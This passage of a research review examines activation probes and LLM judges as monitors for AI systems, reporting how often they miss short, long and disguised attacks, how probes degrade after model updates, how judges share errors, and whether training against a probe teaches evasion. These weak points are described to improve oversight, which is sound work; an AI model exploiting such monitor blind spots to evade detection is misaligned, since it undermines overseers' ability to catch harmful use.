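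| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
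| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |

The researchers combined these errors into one figure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack because attacks are rare. The selected probe's combined error was 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%, but the probe cost over 10,000 times less. Sending only the roughly 8% of prompts with middling probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than either checker alone. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

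Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about 40 times less computation than running one large classifier on every exchange. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness.

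Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to detect personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire trained the probes on invented messages to avoid using customers' data, then tested them on real messages. The best probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the same small Llama model was asked to find the data. However, an even smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, found exact matches as often as the probe and partial matches more often.

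All three products look for something that a careful reader could find in the text, so labels are fairly easy to get and the probe needs no information beyond the text. But the text often doesn't show whether an answer is true. These deployments are therefore good evidence that probes can serve as filters that take little compute, but much weaker evidence that they can assess correctness.

### Losing accuracy without warning

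The attention probe in the Gemini tests shows how a probe can fail unnoticed. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful request. It also raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, so an operator watching only the alarms would have seen nothing wrong. Another design flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, a failure operators would have noticed quickly.

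Kramár and colleagues found two remedies. Training on long prompts worked but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe uses the less demanding remedy, which is to average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. Flash Lite, a language model that reads the text, also missed more than half of the long attacks, so the problem is not limited to probes.

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic conversations generalised well to varied real ones, whereas correctness probes often transferred poorly to new subjects. How well a probe generalises seems to depend on what it detects and how the inputs change, and developers can only test for changes they anticipate.

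Updating the model can also make probes less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties of prompts on two small models, then tested the same probes after updating the models, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data deteriorated most and probes for refusals least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals and that quantization alone had no comparable effect.

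The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels. This involved running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map A from the new activations h′ back to the old ones, so that the old probe could read Ah′ instead of h′. The method worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70. A probe's scores do not indicate whether it needs repair. Duan recommends testing probes again after every fine-tuning.

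### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A probe can also fail from the start on a particular kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model invents a fact. Asked where an obscure person was born, it may name a city at random. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may say Chicago, because it has often read the two names together. The second error comes from the same recall process that produces right answers.

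The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted its errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for an average right answer, they counted the error as based on an association. Existing detection methods separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Part of this difference follows from the sorting, which selects errors that resemble right answers internally. But interventions at other points in the model, not used in the sorting, showed the same resemblance.

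Errors of this kind made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects. A probe may therefore do worst on the subjects people ask about most.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

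n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges based on five small open models, ρ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but with ρ at 0.56 the three together were worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Those three models come from different companies, but frontier judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by adding weaker judges to the frontier ones, but not always better verdicts. On one dataset, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for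 the three strong judges.

### Training on the signal

Training a model to satisfy a monitor can raise the monitor's score without improving the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma. When they later used the trained model's own activations to select responses, the success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This suggests that 360 steps of training had not made the probes unreliable.

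In their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was apparently easier for Gemma than evading the probe, but they consider it plausible that further optimisation would change that. They say more work is needed to find out how well the safeguard holds.

### Stronger oversight or false assurance

One advantage of internal signals is that a probe can check every answer while the model is still writing it. No company can have people read every answer, and running a large judge on each one may double the cost of the service. A probe may also make different mistakes from a checker that reads the text. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers were more correlated with each other than with the probe's scores. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

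Activations can also contain information that the answer does not reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and a model judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. The wrong positions were chosen so that the model could not identify them from the statement alone. On short paths, a probe of the activations scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, they scored 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little hidden information to find.

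The same paper provides one of the better arguments against relying on probes. When models write answers in the ordinary way, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as probes or better. A developer who believes that a probe detects the model's internal uncertainty may only be measuring style, which a simple classifier can do from the text alone.

A probe's accuracy may also come from features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on these by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Researchers can check for this by comparing each probe with a classifier given only the question's year, subject, length and keywords. According to the paper, most probing studies leave out this control.

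Such mistakes are harder to catch from a score alone than from a judge's critique, which a reader can dispute, or a failed test, which a reader can rerun. Goodfire uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often name, and suggests that inspecting these features would show whether a probe depends on irrelevant cues. It describes its features as very interpretable but does not report results from inspecting them.

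The argument that probes improve oversight is convincing when they are added to existing checks, as they are in the deployed systems. If a probe replaces those checks, a model that is confidently wrong may still get a reassuring score. This risk is greatest for factual questions, where nobody can see the error by reading the answer.

### Escalating, abstaining and keeping a signal in reserve

The usual remedy for an uncertain score is to send the answer to a better checker. The Gemini system does this with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and uses the language model for scores in between. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model raised the error rate, because the probe was more reliable on its high-confidence cases.

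People can handle only the last stage. If a service produces a million answers a day, escalating 5.5% of them would give reviewers 55,000 cases a day, far too many for most teams. Escalating 0.05%, the share that Anthropic's system flagged, would give them 500.

Escalation depends on scores that roughly match how often answers are correct, and these are hard to get in some of the fields that need them most. In the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which included medicine, law and finance, the best-calibrated method still had an average calibration error of 0.148, and it was not the method that ranked answers best. The second checker must also make different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic grader and found that passing cases from one to the other gained little, because both were wrong on the same cases.

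A system can also decline to answer or withdraw a claim. Obeso and colleagues found that this removes good answers too, and it works poorly for errors based on associations. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they would get wrong, the models learned to refuse 82% of the questions that produced random inventions, but only 33% of those that produced errors based on associations.

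Developers can protect a monitor by never using it in training. Prasad and colleagues came close to this by using separate probes to detect false claims and to supply rewards. But both sets of probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, and a monitor trained on labels from another source would be better. Developers would also have to avoid using the monitor's scores to choose between training runs, which is a weaker form of training on it.

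None of this catches errors that the probe passes with high confidence. The only way to estimate how many there are is to label a random sample of outputs, including ones that passed.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right and revision corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if the corruption rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong, is below (0.05 × 0.30)/0.95, or about 1.58%. If the true rate is 1%, revision helps slightly.

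An audit of 100 right answers cannot show this. There is a 37% chance that it will contain no corruptions, and even then the true rate could be nearly 3%. Reitich adds half a corruption to the count and one answer to the total, so no corruptions among 88 right answers gives an estimate of 0.6% rather than zero.

To distinguish an observed rate γ from the break-even rate b with 95% confidence, the number of initially right answers has to be about

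n = 1.96² × b(1 − b)/(b − γ)².

With b = 0.0158 and an observed rate of γ = 0.01, n is about 1,780 initially correct answers, of which revision will corrupt about 18. Since 5% of first answers are wrong, the auditor has to sample about 1,875 outputs and grade each one before and after revision. The required sample grows quickly as γ approaches b. If γ were 0.013, n would be about 7,700.

This calculation treats the correction rate as known. The 1,875 outputs include only about 94 wrong first answers, and if revision corrects 30% of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be between 21% and 39%. The break-even point would then be between 1.1% and 2.1%, so the decision is again uncertain.

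Comparing corrections and corruptions directly is better. In this example, revision corrects 1.5% of all outputs and corrupts 0.95%. A sample that matched those rates exactly would need about 3,100 outputs to show a gain with 95% confidence. Because real samples vary, an auditor needs about 6,400 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

For short answers, the auditor can skip most of that grading, because revision cannot have corrected or corrupted an answer it left unchanged. If revision changes 5% of the answers, the auditor has to grade only about 320 pairs. This shortcut does not work for essays, because nearly every revision changes the text.

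The grading also has to be very accurate. A grader who wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, at random each time, would report a corruption rate of about 2% even if revision corrupted nothing. An LLM judge is rarely good enough unless humans check the cases it marks as corrupted. Ten judges' votes on one answer also don't count as ten labels. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another when the test treated votes as independent, but not when it counted each example once.

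The result applies only to the model, prompts and mix of tasks used in the audit. Reitich's experiments with harder and easier problems showed that the mix of tasks matters. Repeating the full audit after every change would be expensive, but a small sample is enough to detect a serious failure. Among 300 right answers, a corruption rate of 1% produces about 3 corruptions, and a rate of 5% about 15.
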